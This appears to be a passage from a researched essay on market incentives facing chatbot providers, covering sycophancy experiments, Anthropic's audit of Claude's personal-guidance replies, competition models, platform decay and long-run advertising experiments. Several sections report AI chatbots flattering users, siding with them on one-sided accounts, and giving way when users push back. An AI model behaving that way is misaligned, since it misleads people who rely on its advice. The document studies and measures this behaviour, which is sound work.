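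A single bliss point, the level of agreeableness users like best, could explain all four results. People prefer agreement to opposition and some validation to none, but they don't want a chatbot to be more agreeable than an ordinary one. If so, the studies only seem to disagree because they compared different levels of agreeableness.

The task probably matters as well. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions involved real money, and the more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so participants could notice that it was less helpful. A user who asks about a quarrel with a friend doesn't find out the correct answer later, and may have come for validation. People could therefore prefer much more sycophancy for personal problems than for tax bills, in which case Conlon and Schwardmann's results are weak evidence about the conversations where flattery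 is most tempting. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm in areas closer to people's identity.

The studies also used different questions. Rating usefulness directs people's attention to the advice, whereas people choosing whom to keep talking to can also consider how the conversation felt. None of the four studies measured whether people came back to a product they were free to leave. OpenAI's A/B test apparently did, and found that they came back more often to HH, but the company has not published the figures.

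OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction will reduce flattery only if people tire of it. The longest of these experiments, a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, found little evidence that they do. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and its lead in helpfulness ratings lasted. Participants were paid to finish the study, so they might have kept using a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned. Still, a provider that replaced today's thumbs-up with a satisfaction score collected three weeks later could end up with much the same chatbot.

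Letting users choose a personality helps people whose tastes differ from the average, but it doesn't solve this problem either, because someone who likes more flattery than is good for her can select it.

A more promising possibility is that a provider could keep most of what users like about a friendly chatbot while having it give the other side of the case. Rathje and colleagues found that people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because of the validation, while their political views hardened because of the one-sided facts. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. If chatbots can please users without giving them a one-sided case, competition for users' approval would do less damage.

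No study has measured whether flattery takes customers from rivals, even where people clearly prefer it. HH was compared with other versions of ChatGPT, and its extra visits may have come from time people would otherwise have spent watching television. The third premise is therefore the least tested part of the argument as it applies to sycophancy.

### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates how often one company's chatbot is sycophantic in real conversations, which experiments can't show. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, an automated system picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another version of Claude then judged whether the replies were sycophantic, as when Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

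| Type of guidance | Conversations with sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|
| All personal guidance | 9% |
| Relationships | 25% |
| Spirituality | 38% |

Relationships made up 12 per cent of these conversations, so they account for about a third of all the sycophantic ones. The figures look low beside the finding that every model is sycophantic, but the studies define sycophancy differently. Conlon and Schwardmann count a reply with six arguments for the user's plan and four against as sycophantic, while the same reply could easily count as non-sycophantic under Anthropic's test. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. These cases were chosen to be hard, and the models were older.

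Users cause some of this flattery themselves. Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18 per cent when people pushed back against its first assessment and 9 per cent when they didn't. They pushed back most often about relationships. A chatbot that learns to satisfy such users learns to give way, even without pressure from advertisers or investors.

Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for its next models. In a stress test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved sycophantically about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The company cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training, because much else changed between the models. It also tested the models on conversations in which earlier models had already given in. This makes the test hard, since the new model has to change course partway through a conversation. But it may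 also exaggerate the progress, because some of the earlier failures happened by chance and would not recur if the test were repeated.

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it attracts users. This seems too strong, since OpenAI made GPT-5 less validating and Anthropic trained against sycophancy in the conversations where users push hardest for it. Both companies had reputations to protect, and OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed. But Anthropic did not report whether people who got the firmer advice were less likely to come back, which is what a rival would most want to know before following its example.

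## When competition between AI providers helps users

A provider that serves its users badly gives its rivals a chance to win them over. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, when users have attention to spare, rivals treat them better than a monopolist does. Newer theory shows that a user can do almost as well with several self-interested providers as with one that cares only about her, even if none of them is trustworthy. But this requires the providers to want different things, and most of them may want the same thing, which is more engagement.

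### A doctor and rival drug companies

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who asks several AI models, each from a different drug company, how to treat her patients. Other things being equal, each model recommends better treatments, but it is also biased toward its own company's drug. A bias toward one drug is a bias against its competitors, so the biases cancel out if every company has a model.

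In the invented table below, a patient does better on drug A than on drug B. Each company values the patient's health as much as the doctor does, but also gains 4 from a prescription for its own drug.

| Treatment | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Drug B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| No drug | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Company B would rather sell drug B, although it is worse for the patient. But the companies' average payoff is 2 higher than the doctor's for either drug, so the drug with the higher average payoff is also the one the doctor prefers.

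The paper's example leaves out the option of no drug, and including it changes the result. This patient would do best without a drug, but both companies want a prescription, and their average ranks drug A first. A cheap generic would have the same problem if its maker had no model to promote it.

### The weighted-mix condition

Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, U₂ and so on be the providers' payoffs. The condition is that there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

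|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here ε is the error in the match. In the doctor's choice between the two drugs, weights of one half and c = −2 give ε = 0.

Collina and colleagues study a game in which each provider commits to a model, and the user then talks to the models and acts. They prove that in every equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider.

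Suppose any company could switch to a fully honest model, and the doctor would then choose the best treatment whichever company switched. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching, so no weighted average of their payoffs rises. But one such average matches the doctor's payoff to within ε, so her payoff is already within 2ε of what she would get from honest advice, which is the best she could do. She doesn't need to know the weights, because they matter only for the proof.

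For competition to help users, the providers have to take each other into account. In another of the paper's examples, a judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. She hears a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence lawyer who wants acquittals, and their payoffs add up to hers. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones acquitted. The judge averages 1.67 instead of 2. Consulting several chatbots may therefore not be enough if each company designs its chatbot as though users had no other.

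### What the user has to know and do

The theorem makes strong assumptions about the user and the market:

- She knows how each model behaves, including when it misleads, before she decides how to use it.
- She draws the right conclusions from what the models tell her and acts on them.
- Providers can't change their models in response to her.
- All providers have the same information, and an honest model could lead her to the best action.
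- She can consult every provider.

The last two assumptions can be relaxed if she tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best. The same guarantee then holds even when no model could identify her best action. This is closer to how a company chooses a supplier and to how people use chatbots, since most rely mainly on one. But she still has to judge correctly which model serves her best, which the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model can't do.

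Another version allows for a user who sometimes makes mistakes and who reports only her current estimates to the models in each round of conversation. Its guarantee is much less practical. Suppose she has four options and wants her estimates to be within 0.1 of the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 99 per cent probability. The paper's formulas then require more than a quadrillion rounds. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized".

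### When every provider wants more use

This hypothetical example applies Collina and colleagues' result to engagement, which they don't do themselves. A student asks two chatbots whether her essay needs more work, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it does. She gains 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 if she doesn't. Without useful advice she keeps working, so she gains 0.6 on average.

Each provider values the user's gain as much as she does. It also earns 2 if she carries on, because she splits the extra time between the two chatbots. If both are evasive, she always carries on and her average gain is 0.6, so each provider gets 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. If one becomes honest, she carries on only when she should, which is 60% of the time. Her average gain rises to 1, but each provider gets only 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, so neither has a reason to become honest.

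Averaging the providers' payoffs doesn't help, because they are identical. Any weighted average is still 2 too high when she carries on and correct when she stops. The smallest possible error is therefore 1, so the theorem guarantees her only 1 − 2 = −1, which is no guarantee.

The bad outcome is possible but not certain. If both chatbots are honest, neither provider gains by becoming evasive, because the student would still get the answer from the other. If the reward for extra use were below 1, each provider would also prefer honesty, because it would care more about giving her the right answer than about keeping her working.

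Now suppose she gives all her extra time to whichever chatbot was honest, so that its provider earns 4 when she carries on. A provider that is honest alone then gets 1 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.4, which is more than 2.6. Both therefore become honest, and each earns 2.2. This reverses the result of the two-chatbot game at the start of this reference, because competition now leaves the providers worse off and the user better off. Providers' disagreement about *which* chatbot she should use helps her if she can tell which one was honest, but it doesn't cancel their shared bias toward getting her to use chatbots more.

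A provider with a different business model could also fix the problem. Suppose one of the two charges a flat fee and loses 1 in computing costs when she carries on, while the other still earns 2. Weights of two thirds and one third now cancel the biases exactly. The flat-fee provider gets 0.4 if it is honest and −0.4 if both are evasive, so it tells her the truth whatever its rival does. Adding more providers that profit from extra use would not have this effect. (In practice, a subscription company may also want frequent use, if frequent users are more likely to renew.)

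### Do providers' biases differ?

Biases might also cancel by accident, since the errors should average out if every company tries to build an aligned model and misses in its own way. Collina and colleagues calculate how many providers this would take, assuming that the errors are independent and average zero. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, bringing the error below 0.1 with 95 per cent probability would take 415 providers by their formula, which is far more independent developers than any consumer market has.

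If different providers' models err in the same direction, adding more providers won't correct the error. All the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned toward the user's own view, so sycophancy looks like a shared bias.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of models can be good when no single model is. They reworded one prompt 100 times to create 100 simulated providers, then compared the providers' answers with a target set of moral judgements and with people's average film ratings. The best weighted mix had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider on moral judgements and 71 per cent less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single provider on films, so the weights matter. The researchers fitted the weights to known answers, and the simulated providers differed in prompt wording rather than commercial incentives, so this is weak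 evidence about commercial biases.

They also simulated competition among up to six providers. In most cases, adding a second provider to a monopoly significantly benefited the user. This suggests a small market can be enough if its providers' biases differ in the right way.

### Many users and personalised chatbots

The original result covers only one user, or many who all want the same thing. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend it to users with different aims and find that it matters whether a provider can treat each user differently.

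Suppose there are two providers and two users, Ann and Ben. One provider gains 1 if Ann acts on the right answer and 2 if Ben stays uninformed. The other has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, it can't inform one user without informing the other. Each provider gains 2 by staying silent and only 1 by being honest, so both stay silent and neither user learns anything.

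With personalisation, a provider can inform only the user it favours. If just one provider does this, it earns 3. But the other has the same incentive, so Ann and Ben both get the right answer and each provider earns 1. The paper compares this to the classic result that rival firms undercut each other when they can offer each customer a separate price.

Collina and colleagues prove that, with personalisation, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knows only what the competing providers all know. The result requires that a provider's payoff be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's payoff be close to a weighted mix of the parts of providers' payoffs that concern her. Only some of the providers have to meet this condition. The guarantee still holds when a new user with unusual aims arrives, whereas without personalisation one newcomer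 can ruin the outcome for everyone else.

The researchers tested the condition on American opinion surveys, treating language models as providers and demographic groups as users. Mixes of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model, and adding models improved the match. Some groups were harder to match than others, and very conservative people were the hardest ideological group to match. Competition might therefore serve some people less well than others, though matching survey answers is very different from serving someone's interests.

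Personalisation doesn't remove a bias that all providers share. If every provider wants more use, personalisation may just make each chatbot better at keeping its user talking. The theorem also assumes that the user can see how each rival would treat her. But a rival she has never used starts without the memory that makes her current chatbot useful.

### When data keeps users with a worse provider

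Even if providers only want more users, competition can leave users with a poor product. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that learn from their users which recommendations work. Each platform picks a learning algorithm, and each user then picks a platform and stays with it.

When two platforms compete for a single user, she gets the best available algorithm. If neither platform offered it, either one could win her by switching to it.

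When there are many users, a platform's quality also depends on how many people supply it with data. Suppose there are 100 users and the algorithms give each user the following benefits.

| Algorithm | Benefit with one user | Benefit with 100 users |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 10 |
| Poor | 3 | 7 |

If everyone is on the platform with the poor algorithm, each user gets a payoff of 7. Anyone who left alone would get only 6, because the better platform would have no data except hers. So everybody stays, although they would all get 10 if they moved together. This resembles the trap that keeps students on TikTok, but here people stay because of the data rather than their friends.

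In general, users can remain with a worse algorithm as long as it serves them at least as well with everyone's data as the better algorithm would with one user's data. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that if platforms have a wide enough range of algorithms to choose from, an equilibrium can have any quality from the best possible with one user's data to the best possible with everyone's. In the example, that range is 6 to 10. Competition still guarantees a minimum, since a platform that offered less than 6 would lose its users.

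A platform that enters first and attracts everyone can settle at that minimum. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that advertising revenue could push quality toward the lower end, while concern for reputation could push it up. In the example, a dominant platform could sacrifice up to 4 units of quality for engagement or advertising before a newcomer could attract any users.

Making the platforms share their data removes this advantage but gives each user a reason to leave the experimenting to others. Suppose that trying an unproven recommendation lowers a user's payoff by 2 and gives the platforms information worth 1 to each of four users. The group gains, but the user who tries it ends up worse off, so a platform that recommends unproven options loses users to one that doesn't. In the paper's examples, users do better with shared data than in the worst equilibrium with separate data, but worse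 than in the best one.

The model probably fits recommendation feeds better than chatbots. Much of a chatbot's ability comes from public text, paid experts and computing power, which a newcomer can get without a large user base. ChatGPT's share of users has fallen below half even though it had by far the most users to learn from.

### More models can mean less choice

Many people use AI through a company that rents its model from another company. For example, the design service Canva has built outside image models into its product. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market with separate model makers, platforms and users. Each platform picks one model, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best, splitting evenly in a tie. A platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get.

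In one of the paper's examples, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users. One model is worth 0.90 to the first group and 0.35 to the second, and the other is worth 0.85 to the first and 0.80 to the second. The platforms choose different models, so each group gets the one that suits it better, and average welfare is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it, and average welfare falls to 0.84.

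The fall occurs, for example, if the new model has a quality of 0.92 for the first group and 0.76 for the second. The platform that serves the first group adopts it because it is better for those users. The other platform could keep its current model and serve only the second group at a quality of 0.80, for a payoff of 0.40. If it also adopts the new model, it gets half of all users at an average quality of 0.84, for a payoff of 0.42. It therefore switches, and the second group loses the model that suited it best.

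The loss in this example is small, but a good new product still made users worse off on average, even though every platform wanted to please its users. Adding platforms can also reduce welfare because platforms may adopt weaker models to avoid direct competition, or keep switching models without settling on one. The paper proves that a new platform does no harm if the existing ones have no reason to change their models after it chooses the best model for itself.

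Wei and colleagues also ran simulations with five versions of an image generator and six invented groups of users. Adding platforms raised welfare, but never to the highest possible level. Adding a strong model that closely resembled an existing one made the platforms more alike.

Counting brands can overstate how much choice users have. Ten companion apps that run on the same model may share its tendency to flatter, in which case comparing them would do little to reveal the problem.

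### Where chatbot users are likely to benefit

Competition is most likely to help users when they can judge quality for themselves, compare providers easily and find providers whose biases differ. Programming comes close to meeting these conditions, because a developer can give two assistants the same task and run the code within minutes, and her employer can test several models before paying for one.

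For shopping advice, whether competition helps users depends more on the providers' biases. If a chatbot recommends a sponsored flight at twice the price of another, a traveller who asks a second chatbot may well find the cheaper one. This works if the chatbots have different sponsors or one has none, but not if the same airline pays them all.

All three conditions are only weakly met when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her partner. She can easily try another chatbot for free, but in a short trial she mostly learns which one is more pleasant to talk to, not which one gives better advice. And if every provider trains its chatbot partly on users' approval, a second opinion may have the same bias as the first.

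## Products that destroy their own value

The harm described so far falls mainly on users, and the provider may benefit from it. But a provider can also damage the trust, user base or legal position that its own product depends on, and doing so isn't always a mistake. An owner who wants quick returns may gain by raising revenue now at the expense of the product's future. Several companies may erode trust they all depend on, because each bears only part of the loss. Or a provider may agree to conflicting demands one at a time until the product suits nobody.

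### Trading the future for revenue now

Suppose a chatbot company that treats its users well keeps all of them and earns 10 a year. If it exploits them, for instance by filling its answers with paid recommendations, it earns 15 in the first year but keeps only 80 per cent of its users each year. Its revenue then falls to 12 in the second year and 9.6 in the third.

The better choice depends on the company's discount factor, f, which is the value it puts on money a year from now as a share of the same money today. Adding up all future revenue gives:

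Value of restraint = 10/(1 − f)

Value of exploitation = 15/(1 − 0.8f)

With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 100 and exploitation about 54. With a discount factor of 0.5, restraint is worth 20 and exploitation 25. The two are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.71.

An owner with a discount factor of 0.5 therefore acts rationally by ruining the product, even though almost nine in ten users leave within ten years. The owner also never has a reason to stop, because the gain from exploiting users and the loss from driving them away both shrink in proportion to the number of users who remain.

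The impatient owner could do even better by selling. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 would pay up to 100 for a product that is worth only 25 to its present owner. Impatience alone therefore shouldn't ruin many products, provided buyers can tell a healthy user base from a failing one. First-year revenue can mislead them, because the failing user base brings in 50% more that year.

Managers may also have shorter time horizons than owners. Exploitation stays ahead in total revenue for five years (50.4 against 50) and falls behind in the sixth. A manager who is paid on total revenue and expects to leave within five years would choose exploitation even without discounting future revenue.

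### Deadlines and rivals

A company that may not survive until next year has to multiply its discount factor by its chance of surviving. Suppose a patient owner, with a discount factor of 0.9, needs new funding every year and has a 55 per cent chance of getting it. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.5, which makes exploitation the better choice.

Fear of being overtaken works the same way. If there is a 25 per cent chance each year that a rival's better model takes all the company's users, the effective discount factor is 0.675, which is just low enough to make exploiting users the better strategy for the company. This assumes that the company faces the same risk however it behaves. If well-treated users are more likely to stay when the better model arrives, the threat gives the company a reason to treat them well.

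Competition can therefore lead a provider to plan for a shorter term even if no rival exploits anyone. Paying chatbot customers often switch when a new model comes out, so a provider may expect to lose many of them whatever it does. Easy switching protects users when they leave because of bad treatment, but it weakens the provider's incentive to treat them well when they leave for other reasons.

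A single deadline does less damage than a yearly one. Suppose investors will close the company unless it earns at least 14 this year. A patient owner would exploit users once, earning 15, and then return to restraint with the 80 per cent of users who remain, which is worth 72 today. The total is 87, compared with 100 without the deadline, but the product survives. But a company that has just reported revenue of 15 may find it hard to tell its investors to expect 8 the next year.

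### Trust that several companies share

A user who gets bad advice from one chatbot may come to distrust all of them. To see how this affects incentives, suppose several companies depend on the same pool of trust, and each one's revenue is proportional to it. If all of them exploit users, trust falls by 20 per cent a year, as before. If only one does, trust falls by that company's share of the 20 per cent, so with four companies it falls by 5 per cent. The companies are all patient, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows what each choice is worth to one company.

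| Companies | Others restrained: restraint | Others restrained: exploitation | Others exploiting: restraint | Others exploiting: exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54 | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 79 | 53 | 54 |
| 4 | 100 | 103 | 43 | 54 |
| 10 | 100 | 127 | 38 | 54 |

A single company chooses restraint. With two companies, each does best by matching the other, so they might both show restraint or both exploit users. With four or more, each gains by exploiting users whatever the others do, and they all end up with 54 instead of the 100 they could have had. Patience doesn't help in this case, but a shared limit would, and the threat of retaliation might if the companies could see what their rivals were doing.

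Google's handling of its search ads shows how a single owner can deal with the problem. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe research at Google on how people learn to ignore ads. People who had seen poor ads became less likely to click on later ads from any advertiser. Google bore all of that loss, and in 2011 it changed its ad-ranking auction to account for each ad's long-term effect on users. No one can do the same for trust in chatbots generally.

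Producers of low-quality AI content, often called "slop", also share the reputation of the platforms that carry it. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) examined online posts about slop, some of which described platforms as "slowly killing their reputation". The posts are evidence of what annoyed users believe, but they don't measure whether quality or use has fallen. Audiences may also adapt. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models people who give more attention to sources they find credible, and finds that good content can survive under some conditions.

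### Giving everyone what they ask for

A product can also lose value because its provider grants too many requests. Suppose a chatbot is worth 5 to each of three groups: advertisers, business customers and people who want company. Each group asks for a feature that would raise the chatbot's value by 3 for itself and lower it by 2 for each of the other groups. For example, advertisers want product suggestions, which get in the way of office work and spoil personal conversations.

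If the provider adds all three features, each group gains 3 and loses 4, so the chatbot is now worth 4 to each group. If a rival product is worth 4.5, all three groups leave, even though each got the feature it asked for.

This could not happen in Bernheim and Whinston's auction if all the groups made truthful offers. Each feature does more harm than good in total, so the groups it hurts would together offer more to keep it out than its supporters would offer to include it. It could happen in a company where a separate team serves each group and is responsible only for that group's metrics.

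Software can often avoid the conflict by giving different people different versions, as ChatGPT does with its choice of personalities. There is less evidence that this conflict ruins products than there is for the other two causes.

### Doctorow's account of platform decay

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner for internet users' rights, coined "enshittification", the best-known name for platform decay, in November 2022. In January 2023 he described it as a life cycle in *Tiktok's enshittification*, a post on his blog, Pluralistic. A platform first treats its users well. Once they can't easily leave, it treats them worse in order to attract business customers, such as sellers and publishers. When those customers depend on it too, it takes the value for its shareholders, and then it dies.

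Amazon is Doctorow's main example. It began by selling goods below cost and offering a clean, useful search. Shoppers paid for a year's delivery in advance and stopped looking elsewhere, so sellers had to be on Amazon. According to Doctorow, sellers were by then paying more than 45 per cent of the sale price in fees, and half of the first five screens of results for "cat bed" were ads.

He thought TikTok was still at an earlier stage. Its staff could push chosen videos into millions of feeds, which persuaded creators that the platform was a good place to find an audience. He compared this to a fairground stall that lets one visitor win a giant teddy bear and carry it around all day.

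Doctorow also explained why a company might exploit its users too much. Exploitation works only "in measured amounts", because even users who find it very hard to leave have a breaking point. But product managers, executives and activist shareholders all prefer quick returns. The problem of shared trust also arises within a single company. If ten product managers each add one more ad, each gets the credit for the revenue from her own ad and perhaps a tenth of the blame when users leave.

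His explanation blames too little competition, unlike the argument that competition pushes products toward engagement. In a later discussion, ECGI's *How to stop enshittification before it kills the internet*, he attributed decay to regulation that allowed high switching costs and let companies eliminate their competitors. He rejected the idea that putting up with a worse service shows that users are content with it.

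### An economist's reply

The economist Paul Belleflamme (2025), in *Are digital platforms bound to decay?*, accepts part of this account. A new platform has to attract two groups that are each waiting for the other to join, so it usually offers one group very generous terms and withdraws them later. Ride-hailing apps, for example, cut drivers' bonuses once they had enough drivers. He also agrees that a dominant platform can exploit its position, and that it tends to do so by lowering quality when users pay nothing.

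He rejects the claim that platforms can take all the value. Users create much of it by being there, so a platform that drives them away has less to take. In his summary, *"Enshittification", Explained*, he adds that a generous start followed by tougher terms can be acceptable if the total value keeps growing. The worry is a platform that offers little at the start and takes a lot later. The distinction matters for chatbots because the end of a subsidy can look like decay. A free tier that gains a few ads may still be a good deal, though a less generous one than investors used to pay for.

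Belleflamme also denies that decay is inevitable or usually fatal. Some large platforms have kept or improved their quality, and dominant ones rarely collapse from greed alone.

His most important disagreement with Doctorow is about the cause. He argues that fierce competition, like dominance, can degrade a platform. His example is China's food-delivery companies. Meituan, Ele.me and JD.com spent billions on discounts, which delighted customers at first. But the companies also squeezed restaurants, drove down riders' pay and eroded their own profits. When riders' conditions get worse, customers get worse delivery.

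The delivery companies competed on price, so the example doesn't show that competing for engagement has the same result. It does show that adding competitors doesn't reliably solve the problem. Belleflamme thinks monopoly tends to produce a slow, lasting decline, while extreme competition tends to produce a fast one.

### Long experiments with advertising

If exploiting users drives them away slowly, only a long experiment can detect the effect. Google and the music service Pandora both ran such experiments.

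Google needed to separate what users had learned from the immediate effect of seeing more ads, so Hohnhold and colleagues showed two groups different ads for a few months and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen earlier. Partly because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) suggests that other websites could also show fewer ads without losing money in the long run.

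The researchers worked for Google on its search ads, and neither account gives revenue figures. The change also dates from the early years of smartphones, so it isn't evidence of how many ads Google shows now. Still, it is a clear case of a company finding that it had been showing more ads than was in its own interest.

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment, run from 2014 to 2016, in which Pandora varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard. By the end, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2 per cent. The effect took more than a year to level off, and a one-month experiment would have found only a third of it. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, rather than listening for less time on the days they used Pandora.

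But the loss was small compared with the increase in advertising. The group with the most ads heard 38 per cent more ads per hour than usual and listened only 3 per cent less, so it heard about a third more ads in total. Extra ads also led some listeners to buy the ad-free subscription. Pandora did not allow the researchers to publish an analysis of profits, so the experiment doesn't show whether fewer ads would have been more profitable. But a short test greatly understates how many listeners a company will lose, so a company that relies on one could make a bad decision where the loss is larger.

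A second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, found another reason companies can misjudge the effects of ads. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A company that checked the results after six months would see the full gain in subscribers but only part of the loss in listening.

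Other recent experiments suggest that users tolerate a lot of advertising. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension that hid 82 per cent of ads for some of them. This increased their time on Facebook by only 6 per cent. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a field experiment that varied the number of search ads from one to six. More ads raised advertising revenue but led people to install fewer apps. The paper also cites Moshary's study of an online marketplace, where ads reduced sales but earned more than the lost commissions.

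### When lower quality takes years to hurt

The clearest reversals come from changes to content quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey et al., 2024) collects several from large platforms, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) adds more.

| Platform and change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, weaker filters against clickbait and similar content | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years |
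| YouTube, "trashy" videos ranked lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook, only relevant notifications sent | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

In a test, Microsoft deliberately gave Bing users worse search results. The users put more effort into refining their searches, which could have been mistaken for engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

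Facebook and YouTube were like the company in the example that trades its future for revenue, except that they discovered the problem in time. Once a provider knows that clickbait will drive users away, removing it is in the provider's own interest. Better measurement can therefore prevent some self-destructive choices even if nobody at the company cares about user welfare.

But reversals of this kind seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually point the same way, and that published research exaggerates the exceptions because they are more interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time.

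Two months is short compared with the year at Pandora or the two years at Facebook. Companies usually stop a test early if it looks bad, so few long tests of harmful changes exist. The experts also said reversals are more common in some areas, including content quality and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue until players leave. A provider under pressure is likely to make these kinds of changes.

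Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking posts by engagement keeps more users than showing them in chronological order, with effects that last for months or years. Platforms retained even more users when they added measures of quality. The engagement that a provider can measure in a week is therefore often a reasonable guide to how its product will do later, and the danger to the product's value comes mainly from features that win attention by making it worse.

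### What is known about AI products

Perplexity, an AI search company, is the closest example of a chatbot maker giving up revenue to protect trust. It began testing ads in 2024 and started removing them in late 2025. An executive said the ads had made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. The company now relies on subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month. It has not ruled out bringing ads back, according to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*.

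Perplexity has published no experiment to support this decision, and a company that sells subscriptions benefits from seeming trustworthy. OpenAI, by contrast, introduced a larger, visual ad format in October 2026, described in its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Both companies may be right about their own users, since someone who pays for accurate research probably minds ads more than someone who uses a free assistant to plan dinner.

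OpenAI first reported that ads had not affected trust only a month after the ads began, which was too soon to detect a loss as slow as Pandora's. ChatGPT has not yet carried ads for a year, so nobody can have measured a similarly slow loss there. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment on flattery was also too short to detect one. Users might react faster to a chatbot than to a radio service, but no published study settles this.

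### Why criticised platforms survive

The main objection to this argument is that many heavily criticised platforms are still thriving. Doctorow wrote in 2023 that decay kills platforms, and pointed to Google, which had just laid off 12,000 people and was panicking over chatbots. Google has since built one of the most popular chatbots. Belleflamme observes that dominant platforms often survive in a degraded but profitable state.

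This is strong evidence against the last stage of Doctorow's life cycle, at least as a general rule, but much weaker evidence that users are well served. In the discounting example, the company had only two choices, one of them ruinous. Suppose it can also exploit users mildly, earning 12 a year and keeping 99 per cent of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about 110, more than restraint. A patient company would choose it, and if new users replaced the 1 per cent who left, the product could thrive indefinitely while serving people worse than it could have.

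*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model. As ads become more valuable, the platform shows its content to more people but invests less in the quality of that content. Nothing collapses, and every step is profitable. (Ji and colleagues found that advertising can improve a cheap plan, but they assumed that ads are worth more when the service is better.)

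A patient company therefore protects its product more reliably than it protects its users. Facebook could have survived because the company learned to limit how much it exploits users, or because most users like it. We need evidence about welfare to tell which, such as the finding that some students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together.

Chatbot providers probably have less room to exploit their users than social networks do, because people can leave a chatbot without losing touch with friends. A provider that misjudges how much exploitation users will tolerate could lose them quickly, so a patient provider would be careful. The providers most likely to ruin their products are those that expect to run out of money, or to be overtaken, before the damage shows.

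## Changing the incentives through prices, limits and law

The fifth premise is that no agreement, price or law stops providers from pursuing engagement at users' expense. By late 2026 several governments had begun to regulate harms to children and the most severe harms, so the premise no longer fully held in those cases. It still largely held for adults who use a product more than they would like. Of the proposed remedies, better measurement addresses the first premise, prices and taxes change what providers earn from engagement, and time limits reduce how much of users' time providers can take from rivals.

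### Training on what users value later

Providers that pursue engagement because it is easy to measure could try to measure something better. A provider could ask users a month later whether a conversation had helped them, and train its chatbot on the answers. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the chatbot would then learn from the user's reflective self instead of the impulsive one. Social media platforms have similarly added measures of quality to their rankings, and kept more users as a result.

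Some useful measures are already in providers' logs. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A chatbot company could track the same things at almost no cost. They are imperfect signs of harm, since a nurse on night shifts may have good reasons to talk to a chatbot at 3 a.m., but they would show the company where to look.

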